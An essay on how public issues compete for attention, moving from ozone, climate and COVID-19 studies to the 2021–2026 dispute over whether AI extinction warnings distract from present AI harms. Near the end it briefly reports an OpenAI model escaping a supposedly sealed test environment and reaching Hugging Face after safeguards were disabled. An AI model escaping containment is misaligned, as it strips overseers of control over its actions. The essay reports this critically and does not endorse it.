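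In *Knowledge, Ignorance and the Popular Culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that people understood the ozone problem unusually well for a scientific subject because it matched a picture they already had. A shield protects the Earth, a hole opens in it, and dangerous rays get through, much as in a film about spaceships. The remedy was just as easy to understand. Climate change had no comparable picture, so Ungar argued that people used the ozone one and thought the hole caused warming.

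This may at first have given people some reason to worry about climate change when they would otherwise have ignored it. But it also suggested the wrong remedies. When Ann Bostrom, Granger Morgan and colleagues asked people in Pittsburgh about climate change in the early 1990s, some proposed giving up spray cans, although American sprays had contained almost no CFCs for over a decade. Someone who blames spray cans for warming has little reason to support limits on coal, and may think that governments have already solved the problem.

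In a survey of Americans published in 2000, Richard Bord, Robert O'Connor and Ann Fisher tested whether confusion about the causes of warming affected people's willingness to act. Knowing what does and does not cause warming was the best predictor of whether people said they would change their habits or vote for new climate policies. The survey does not prove that the confusion reduced support, because people who follow the subject closely may be better informed and more willing to act. But it suggests that concern about ozone was of limited use to the climate campaign until people learned that the two problems had different causes.

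## 1972 to the 2020s: studies of whether public issues compete for attention

American interest in nuclear weapons faded after the 1963 test ban, and interest in the ozone layer faded after the 1978 spray-can ban, although both dangers remained. The economist Anthony Downs thought that interest in most public problems followed the same pattern. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he named this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

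At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that somebody can solve it quickly. In the third stage they learn that a solution would require sacrifices, including some of their own. Many people who hate smog, for example, also like driving. Interest then declines because people grow discouraged or bored, or find the subject too unpleasant to think about. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention. Researchers have recorded such short-lived interest in climate change, environmental disasters and the extinction of species, among other subjects (Jarić 2023).

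Rival issues play only a small part in this account. Downs noted that by the fourth stage, some newer problem is usually causing alarm, and its novelty draws people away. But people are already losing interest in the older problem by then, so the newer one may speed up the decline but does not start it.

Downs also wrote that agencies and programs that a government sets up while people are alarmed nearly always outlast the public's interest, and that the problem keeps a higher average level of attention than it had before the public discovered it. The U.S. government has usually created and reorganized the most agencies in a field during the peak of public concern or just afterwards. Losing a few months of attention at that peak could therefore mean that Congress doesn't pass a law it otherwise would have.

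The environment was Downs's main example. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, reviewed American polls and found that support for protecting it had lasted and had recently risen substantially. People can support a cause without paying much attention to it, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Downs's cycle. Surma, in *The Deteriorating Environment Is a Public Concern*, makes a related point about a 2024 survey in which 88% of people were worried about the state of nature. The figure doesn't show where nature ranks against immigration or the economy.

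### Limited space in newspapers and legislatures

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, argued that newspapers, legislatures and other public forums each have a finite "carrying capacity." A front page has room for only so many stories and a committee has only so many hours, however many serious problems exist. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarize the theory, a few problems become famous, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most get little.

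These forums also influence one another. A problem in the news is more likely to get a legislative hearing, which produces more news coverage. A problem that drops off the front page may therefore drop off the legislature's agenda too.

Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication researcher, turned the idea of limited space into a mathematical model in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992). Zhu argued that the capacity for issues shrinks at each step from interest groups, which can raise a great many, to the news, the public and finally the government's budget. At the time, the front page of *The New York Times* usually had eight stories and one photograph, or seven stories and two photographs. Television networks fit 12 to 15 stories into a 22-minute newscast. Even when pollsters let people name as many problems as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

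Zhu's equation for any one issue is:

change in P = b × Σ(M × Q) − c × Σ(N × P)

P is the percentage of people who call the issue the country's most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name a competing issue. M is the number of news stories about the issue, and N is the number about the competing issue. All the values on the right side of the equation come from the previous period. Σ means adding up over every competing issue, and b and c measure how easily news changes people's minds.

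In an example with invented figures, 20% of people name the budget deficit and 30% name a war. In one week the news includes 10 stories about the deficit and 20 about the war, and b and c are both 0.002. The deficit gains 0.002 × 10 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points from people who had named the war and loses 0.002 × 20 × 20 = 0.8 points to the war, a net loss of 0.2 points.

Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks, from June 1990 to April 1991. The news data came from front-page stories in *The New York Times* and stories on the three main networks' evening broadcasts, and the opinion data came from 16 national polls. The deficit and the war drew public attention from each other with about equal strength, but at different times. The war gained attention after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again as fighting approached,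 while the deficit gained it around the government shutdown that October.

The results for the recession were different. More news about the deficit or the war led more people to name the recession, apparently because reporters covering either subject often speculated about damage to the economy. News about the recession seemed to draw people away from naming the deficit or the war, but neither effect was statistically significant.

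Zhu counted four of the six relationships as support for the zero-sum theory, including two that were not significant. With only 16 polls, Zhu also had to estimate opinion in most weeks from the polls on either side. A more basic problem is that the polls asked people to name the most important problem, so one issue could gain only if another lost. Gallup's figures on nuclear war, which dropped steeply after 1959, have the same weakness. Some people may have found war almost as frightening as before, even though it moved down the list.

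The theory also has exceptions, which Zhu acknowledged. James Hertog, Emily Kahn and John Finnegan had found that news coverage of AIDS, cancer or sexually transmitted diseases either had no effect on coverage of the other two or increased it. Like the recession and the war, these subjects are related, and a story about one can easily lead a reader to another.

### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have proposed that people have limited emotional resources, and that someone who becomes more worried about one threat therefore becomes less worried about others. According to *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, Elke Weber, a psychologist at Princeton, coined the term "finite pool of worry" for this idea in 2006.

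Błaszczyk and Dyczek review the early evidence in *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (2025). Among Argentine farmers, greater concern about the climate went with less concern about politics. Concern about climate change also seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the economic crisis that began in 2008. But a recession can lower concern without using up people's capacity to worry, because it gives them a reason to doubt a problem whose remedies look expensive. Lorraine Whitmarsh found that the decline in Britain took the form of doubt about whether climate change was real or serious.

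The four theories predict different effects:

| Theory | Where the limit is | Likely effect of a new issue on an older one |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | The patience of the general public | It fades somewhat sooner than it would have anyway |
| Carrying capacity | Newspapers, legislatures and other forums | It loses its place |
| Zero-sum agenda | News, public priorities and especially budgets | Fewer people call it the most important problem, and it may get less money |
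| Finite pool of worry | Each person's emotions | People worry about it less |

### How movements help one another

Sociologists who study protest have found more signs of cooperation. In *Social Movement Spillover*, Meyer and Whittier (1994) argued that movements are not "distinct and self-contained," using the example of the women's movement's influence on the peace movement, including the Freeze campaign of the 1980s. Peace groups adopted feminist ideas and protest methods. More women became leaders, and some groups copied feminist ways of making decisions without a hierarchy. The influence spread through coalitions, people and social circles that the two movements shared, and changes in the wider society.

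The disarmament movement had drawn women into politics in the early 1960s, and it thus got some help from the women's movement in return. The women's movement may have lost something in the process, since an organizer who joins a second movement usually has less time for the first. Sharing people can therefore help one movement (spillover) while taking effort away from the other (crowding out).

King and Soule (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, studied competition among peace, women's and environmental organizations. According to AcaWiki, their data came from protests that *The New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1986 and covered groups active in New York State. Where groups competed more, they specialized in a narrower range of goals and tactics. Specialized groups were less likely to survive unless a few large organizations dominated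 their movement. In that case, a small group could survive on supporters the large ones neglected.

King and Soule measured dominance with an index that economists use for industries:

concentration = sum of (each group's share of the movement's activity)²

Four equal groups give a concentration of 0.25. If one group has 70% of the activity and three have 10% each, it is 0.52. The competition here is within a movement, and a peace group may well lose more volunteers to another peace group than to an environmental one, since the two peace groups recruit the same people. A group that newspapers stopped covering could also be mistaken for one that had closed.

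In a 2014 article on American protests from 1960 to 1995, Wooseok Jung, King and Soule argued that two issues were more likely to appear at the same protest if they were culturally similar and differed in status. Women's rights and peace were one such pair. They also found that combining issues changed how prominent each became, so a joint protest could affect the attention each issue got later.

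Larson and Lizardo (2019), in *Institutional Movement Logics*, identified six common combinations of issues, tactics and targets in the same 36 years of protests. Some combinations were more stable than others, and the overall pattern shifted twice, so causes that help each other in one decade may have little connection in the next.

### COVID-19 as a test

The pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to test these ideas because it frightened people worldwide within a few weeks, for reasons unrelated to how interesting or worrying climate change was at the time.

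In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) examined every link that people in the United States shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of material about climate change dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly that fall during record wildfires, and then declined again.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, compared tweets about climate change with the numbers of COVID-19 cases and deaths. The sample was nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). When cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. This happened even though more people were using Twitter. Traditional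 news organizations also covered climate change more in 2021, so a drop in news coverage alone cannot explain the decline in public attention.

Surveys of worry gave a different result. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown, for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change hardly changed. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

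Respondents also compared COVID-19 and climate change directly. For the future of the United Kingdom, 43% called COVID-19 the bigger threat and 42% chose climate change. For the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Evensen and colleagues found that the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half when the COVID-19 pandemic began, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% over the next few months. Added tweets about the pandemic would have lowered the share even if people had kept tweeting about climate as often as before. But even if those tweets had made up a tenth of the total, the share would have fallen only to about 0.13%. Interest would probably have declined somewhat without COVID-19, because the earlier year had included youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires.

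*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful of these studies because it measured both attention and worry. It tracked them for several threats in three countries throughout the pandemic. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence of a finite pool of worry.

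| Study | Evidence | Attention to climate change | Concern about climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spisak and colleagues | All links shared on Facebook in the United States | Down 80% in spring 2020 | Not measured |
| Smirnov and Hsieh | Nearly 19 million tweets | Fell as cases and deaths rose | Less fear and anger in tweets |
| Evensen and colleagues | Two surveys of 1,858 people; about 124 million tweets | Share of tweets down 56% | Almost unchanged |
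| Sisco and colleagues | Surveys, tweets and news in three countries | Fell | Did not fall |

Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite two other surveys, one that found a small drop in concern in Norway and one that found an increase across several European countries.

Smirnov and Hsieh's result on emotions could reflect a finite pool of worry or a change in who was tweeting about the climate. If the angriest people switched to tweeting about the pandemic, the remaining climate tweets would be calmer even if nobody had become less worried about the climate. Evensen and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning the same people more than once. But their questions were mostly about beliefs, and someone can believe that a problem is serious without feeling anxious about it.

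### Why worry can hold steady while attention falls

Attention takes time, so someone who spends an evening reading about a virus cannot spend it reading about melting glaciers. Worry, at least as surveys measure it, is closer to an opinion, which people can keep without thinking about it. A woman whose father is in the hospital may not read about the climate for months and still tell a pollster it is a very serious problem. She can also rate the virus at five out of five without lowering her rating of anything else.

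Public concern about a problem probably lasts longer when the problem is familiar. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the recession of 2008. Opinions about a subject tend to become more stable as people learn about it, so another crisis may more easily displace a problem that the public has only just discovered.

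Long neglect could still reduce worry. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven, quoted in AZoLifeSciences' *Fading attention to environmental issues may have a lasting impact* (2020), argues that people see less danger in a threat when they are too distracted to notice it. The pandemic may not have lasted long enough to test this fully. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (September 2025) found that the link between the pandemic and the emotions in climate tweets was strongest in 2020 and weaker in the next two years. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were out of the headlines for most of fifteen years.

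Worry may also have little political effect if people don't express it. Kennedy noticed the women who marched outside the White House, but a president is less likely to notice people who still fear nuclear war and have stopped marching.

### Does a war reduce concern about the climate?

War should be a severe test of the finite pool of worry, because people under attack have more urgent worries than most people do. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in government-controlled parts of Ukraine. Błaszczyk and Dyczek used the answers to compare how much the Russian invasion had affected people's lives with how much they worried about experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years.

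Just over half the respondents said the war had changed their lives completely. Of these, 56% were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those who reported a relatively low impact. The difference remained after Błaszczyk and Dyczek adjusted for age, sex and region. Among people who reported a large but not complete change, however, only 40% were highly worried, and after the same adjustments they did not differ significantly from the low-impact group.

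Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a terrible experience destroys people's sense of safety and makes other disasters easier to imagine. But they surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether the war had changed anyone's mind about the climate. Some people may simply be more anxious than others, or more inclined to choose the highest number on any scale. Ukraine was also having a drought, which may have made people worry about the climate. The survey is better evidence that people can worry severely about a war and also worry about the climate than that one worry causes the other.

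Reminders of a crisis can still affect what people want governments to do. In large survey experiments described by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, Philipp Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies. Adrian Rinscheid and Sebastian Koos found no such drop when they mentioned the war in Ukraine in an experiment in Germany. The difference is hard to explain, but the first result is plausible even if worry stays constant, because people who are equally worried about two threats may still want the government to deal with the more urgent one first.

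Concern can also increase support for spending. *Credible Threat* finds that people who saw pandemic coronavirus or climate change as more threatening were more willing to have the government pay for research on that problem. But this doesn't show how they would divide a fixed sum between the two.

### Where issues are most likely to compete

Issues are most likely to compete for something that has a fixed size and that only one issue can use at a time, such as the top of a front page, an hour of a committee's schedule or a grant restricted to one field. Zhu quotes the political scientist Robert Eyestone, who observed that politicians themselves "often prefer to deal with one problem at a time."

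The deal that dropped rollover rules in exchange for airbags was this kind of competition, over the contents of a single bill. Sherwood Rowland's use of a grant for radioactivity research to study CFCs was another example, because the grant was a fixed amount.

Readers have limited time, even though websites have almost unlimited space. In the four months after the *Sewol* ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, which many people also blamed. This happened in online news, on blogs and on Twitter.

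Two issues can sometimes share attention even when the total amount is fixed. News about the Gulf War reminded people of the recession, and Senator Chafee's 1986 hearings dealt with both the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Sharing is easier when the issues have a common cause or remedy than when each needs its own witnesses and law.

Researchers know less about how issues compete for attention in legislatures and foundations than in the news. Steady public worry in surveys is therefore weak evidence that an issue has lost nothing, because a committee could cancel its only hearing on the subject without changing the survey results.

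## 2021–2026: the dispute over AI risks and the evidence gathered on it

With AI, too, researchers have mostly studied what individuals think, while the critics who warn of distraction usually worry about legislatures, regulators and foundations.

### Are worries substitutes or complements?

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a prominent version of the argument more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In *The AI we should fear is already here* (2021), he complained that alarm about AI focused too much on a distant time when machines might equal or surpass people at most tasks. According to MIT News, he called for oversight in the article because AI was already affecting jobs, criminal justice and democratic politics.

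In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Scott Alexander objected that a technology's present harms are not evidence against future ones. He expected AI to cause unemployment but saw at most a faint sign of it so far, which made unemployment a poor example of a present harm.

Some readers then suggested a better version of Acemoglu's argument. Public interest in AI is limited, they said, so worry about superintelligence uses up interest that unemployment or autonomous weapons need. Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* by trying the same reasoning on other subjects:

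- People should worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality.
- People should worry about new COVID-19 variants in poor countries instead of obstruction in Congress.
- People should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war.

All three sound odd. Concern about one kind of police abuse tends to help campaigns against another, which makes them complements, like printers and ink. Congress and COVID-19 are so unrelated that concern about one hardly affects the other. Acemoglu would be right only if the two kinds of AI risk were substitutes, like tea and coffee, and Alexander could think of almost no other worries that are.

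The comparison between nuclear war and Ethiopia is the closest match to the AI dispute, because it sets a speculative catastrophe against a smaller harm that is already happening. Alexander thought nobody would ever make that argument, but the board of SANE, the test-ban group, made nearly the same choice in 1966 when it put the Vietnam War ahead of disarmament. An organization with a small staff can set its priorities this way even if the argument would sound strange in a newspaper.

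Alexander's argument about money was stronger. Research on catastrophic AI risk then depended on donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which tries to prevent existential risks. If the fund had stopped supporting AI research, it would probably have moved the money to work on pandemics or nuclear war, not algorithmic bias. This reasoning applies less well to governments, which may pay for research on both catastrophic AI risk and algorithmic bias from one budget.

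### The extinction statement and its critics

The dispute reached a much larger audience in the spring of 2023. The organizers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* acknowledged a broad range of urgent AI risks in their introduction and said they wanted to make the most severe ones easier to discuss. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that they had avoided a long list of proposals because it "dilutes the message." They evidently also thought attention was scarce.

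The next month, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that talk of doomsday lets executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert." The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," a line the philosopher Huw Price quotes in his response, *Big bang, low bar*.

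Wong (2023) collected more objections in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said people were using a "ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said talk of extinction distracted from "tractable areas that we could start working on today." She added that today's harms fall mainly on marginalized groups, so they are easier to ignore than a collapse that would also hurt the privileged.

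Both also disliked the new AI agency that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed to the Senate. Raji thought an agency would take decades to approach its goals, and by then institutions might depend on AI too heavily for regulators to do much. Whittaker expected the companies to make it ineffective. Wong's interviewees preferred measures governments could take immediately, such as enforcing civil rights and consumer protection laws against discriminatory or deceptive software.

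In October 2023 the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." Researchers could test this version of the criticism.

Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied from the safety side that work on current problems could help prevent extinction as well.

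Some of the 2023 objections depended on the belief that AI would not improve much. Whittaker, for example, saw no "fundamental step changes" in GPT-4. Progress since then has disproved that belief, and Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that people would need to have their "head in the sand" to think of current AI as a stochastic parrot, a program that only recombines the text it learned from. He praised AI's mathematical proofs but rejected the faith that everything would work out. Greater capability makes the risk of extinction harder to dismiss, but it can also make fraud and job losses worse, so it does not settle how to divide attention between the two kinds of risk.

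### A contest over status

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with the police overlooked who the advocates are. Mostly the same people complain about police corruption and incompetence, so a newspaper that treats them as authorities helps both causes. The best-known advocates on extinction and on biased algorithms are different people, and many distrust each other. If a government acts to prevent extinction, it implies that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right and Timnit Gebru was wrong, and officials may then pay less attention to Gebru on every other subject.

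Byrnes compared this to American drug policy. Someone who wants more addiction clinics might well call military action against drug cartels a distraction, because supporters of the two policies oppose each other on most other subjects.

This account helps explain why people quarrel over the two kinds of AI risk but seldom over two kinds of police misconduct. It also fits Kak's complaint about who counts as an expert. But it can make the critics sound more tribal than they are. One skeptic replied to Byrnes that, to someone who finds AI extinction absurd, the two risks are like police corruption and demonic possession. A police reformer who woke up to headlines about possessed officers, and was then asked only about demons in an interview, would have good reason to call demons a distraction. The reformer might also fear looking foolish later for having gone along with the story.

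The skeptic's reply works well for an interview, which has a fixed length. But over several months, a news organization can assign more reporters to a subject, as many did with Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022. The reply also illustrates Häggström's point that much depends on whether the danger is real.

### Attention and money in 2023

Much of the early evidence comes from Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the safety side of the dispute. He looked for signs that present harms received less attention after the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues cite his 2023 data in their defense of existential risk research.

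Governments differed in how much attention they gave to present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive." At Britain's international summit on AI safety in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international efforts and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

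Grunewald also analyzed Google searches from January 2022 onward. News about ChatGPT could raise searches for both extinction and algorithmic bias, so a simple comparison would make the two look like allies. The analysis therefore adjusted for interest in AI generally. In simplified form, the model was:

searches for a topic = b × searches about existential risk + c × searches about AI + other influences

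A negative b would suggest distraction, and a positive one spillover. The table gives some of the estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for each subject usually vary. The last column compares the period after the surge in concern about extinction with the months between ChatGPT's release and that surge.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in existential risk searches | Change in searches after the surge |
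|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a prominent critic | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The talk of extinction had a clearly positive effect on searches for two of the 14 subjects and a clearly negative effect on searches for two others. For the remaining ten, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Searches for copyright grew strongly, but the model suggests they would have grown even more without the talk of extinction. The model is crude, as Grunewald admitted, because other events could have affected several subjects at once. Searches are also a poor guide to what a legislator or donor does, because a search takes only a few seconds.

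Several critics of AI companies gained followers on Twitter at least as quickly during and after the surge as before it. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps in followers. Journalists who covered the extinction statement needed someone to dispute it, which may have helped the critics.

Grants also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to decide on grants, so some of the money may reflect priorities from before the surge. The figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely,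 but they cannot show whether the foundations would have given more if nobody had talked about extinction.

### Experiments on public opinion

The best evidence about individuals comes from three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in the first half of 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people online and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its present harms, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

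Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also calculated stricter, adjusted results.

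| Experiment | What people rated | Effect of headlines about extinction | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 people in the US | AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | Yes |
| February | AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| May, 3,000 people in the US and UK | Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| May | Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | No, but only just |
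| June, 4,800 people in the US | AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.25 | Yes |
| June | AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| June | Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| June | Impact of present harms (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but there is no consistent sign that they made people less worried about anything else. Only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in May suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Based on the June figures, any true fall was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But that experiment included only Americans, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect in Britain.

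The evidence that warnings about extinction increase concern about present harms is also weak. The increase was clear in February, but in June it was smaller and not significant after adjustment. These results are better described as showing no large effect than as showing spillover.

Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential risks and thought AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about the same. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes's cautious conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

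The experiments tested brief exposure to a few headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. They also let people rate every risk highly, as the climate surveys done during the pandemic did. And participants read what the researchers gave them. If newspapers run stories about extinction in place of stories about bias, the public may hear less about bias, even though reading those stories doesn't change people's opinions.

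### Four alleged effects on policy

Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional version of the claim in more detail, reconstructing it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to focus on future AI in their proposed laws. The second is that these effects distract from real harms.

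Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent, but attribute this to the wealth and power that executives had before anyone listened to warnings about extinction. Many academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement. The researchers concede that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, though companies in many industries do the same.

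On the third effect, they found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. For example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024. This is weak evidence because a company has to respond to an embarrassing product even if it would rather discuss something else. They also cite a complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that wanted to frighten the public would have little reason to block such reports.

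Their best evidence concerns politicians. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, then vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. If fear of extinction had dominated the state's agenda, he would more likely have done the opposite.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but accept that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction "in principle and in practice." Their case is weaker because it relies partly on Grunewald's data, which means the two analyses are not independent. It is also weaker because co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 letter calling for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Neither problem affects their argument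 about California.

### Coalitions, and the reverse claim

Narayanan was one of the critics who changed their minds. In May 2023, he, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard responded to the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, where they asked whether the threat was as pressing as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in April 2025, Narayanan wrote, "I was wrong about the distraction argument," and added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

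Narayanan distinguished two versions of the claim. Talk of extinction might change individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, or it might weaken the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thought events had not supported the second version either. He wrote that since Biden's executive order, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

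The fight over state laws in 2025 is a plausible example. The Senate considered stopping states from regulating AI, which threatened laws on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz but abandoned it within a day, and the proposal failed, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter, had just complained that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight." At least before the proposal failed, the movement hardly looked strong enough to have pushed other issues off the agenda, though a losing campaign can still take up legislators' time.

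Some people on the safety side make the reverse claim, that campaigns about present harms damage work on catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky has complained that small modern issues derailed the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Others argue that Republicans came to associate the word "safety" with left-wing efforts to make AI less biased, and so stopped listening to warnings about catastrophe. Another concern is that people who think bias is AI's main problem may back a quick fix that doesn't address the larger danger and draws money and talented people away from work on it.

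President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both extreme risks and present harms. This gives the reverse claim some support, because people who object to one part of a combined policy may oppose all of it. But Trump also objected to the order as a burden on AI companies, so he might well have revoked one that covered only extreme risks.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read about present harms and then rated existential risks, so the data could show whether such headlines lower individual concern about catastrophe. The experiments were not designed to test whether a party's dislike of one campaign spreads to another, and the data could not show it.

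### The corporate-plot charge in 2026

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who still worked at the company, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) responded in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that legislators urgently needed to deal with fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but criticized journalists for not asking where the pair's claims came from. He cited the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who has said that talk of existential threats may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not."

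Ball also argued that such talk hides who is responsible. An OpenAI model had gotten out of a supposedly sealed test environment and reached the data platform Hugging Face. Many news reports said it had "gone rogue." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The incident got plenty of attention, but people may have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Better security at OpenAI would still have served people worried about either kind of risk.

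In October, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball accused Silicon Valley's giants of ruthlessly cultivating a myth about the extraordinary men who build AI, though he thought they now seemed to believe it themselves. The AI Now Institute (2025) had similarly complained that the goal of building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, had gained priority over "all other ends." On this view, utopian promises distract from present harms as much as warnings of extinction do, so silencing the warnings would solve only part of the problem.

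Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to people who think the warnings are a deliberate trick. Some say the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, and others say they want to distract from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular theory is that the companies want rules only a few large firms could satisfy.

Alexander answered that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, and others gave up large amounts of stock. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Alexander also thought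 a plot of this kind would be incredibly foolish.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence that they never exploit it, since a lobbyist can use a sincere warning as easily as a false one. People at the same company can have very different aims. Alexander quotes a former OpenAI adviser who in 2017 proposed an international coalition to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how to raise more money.

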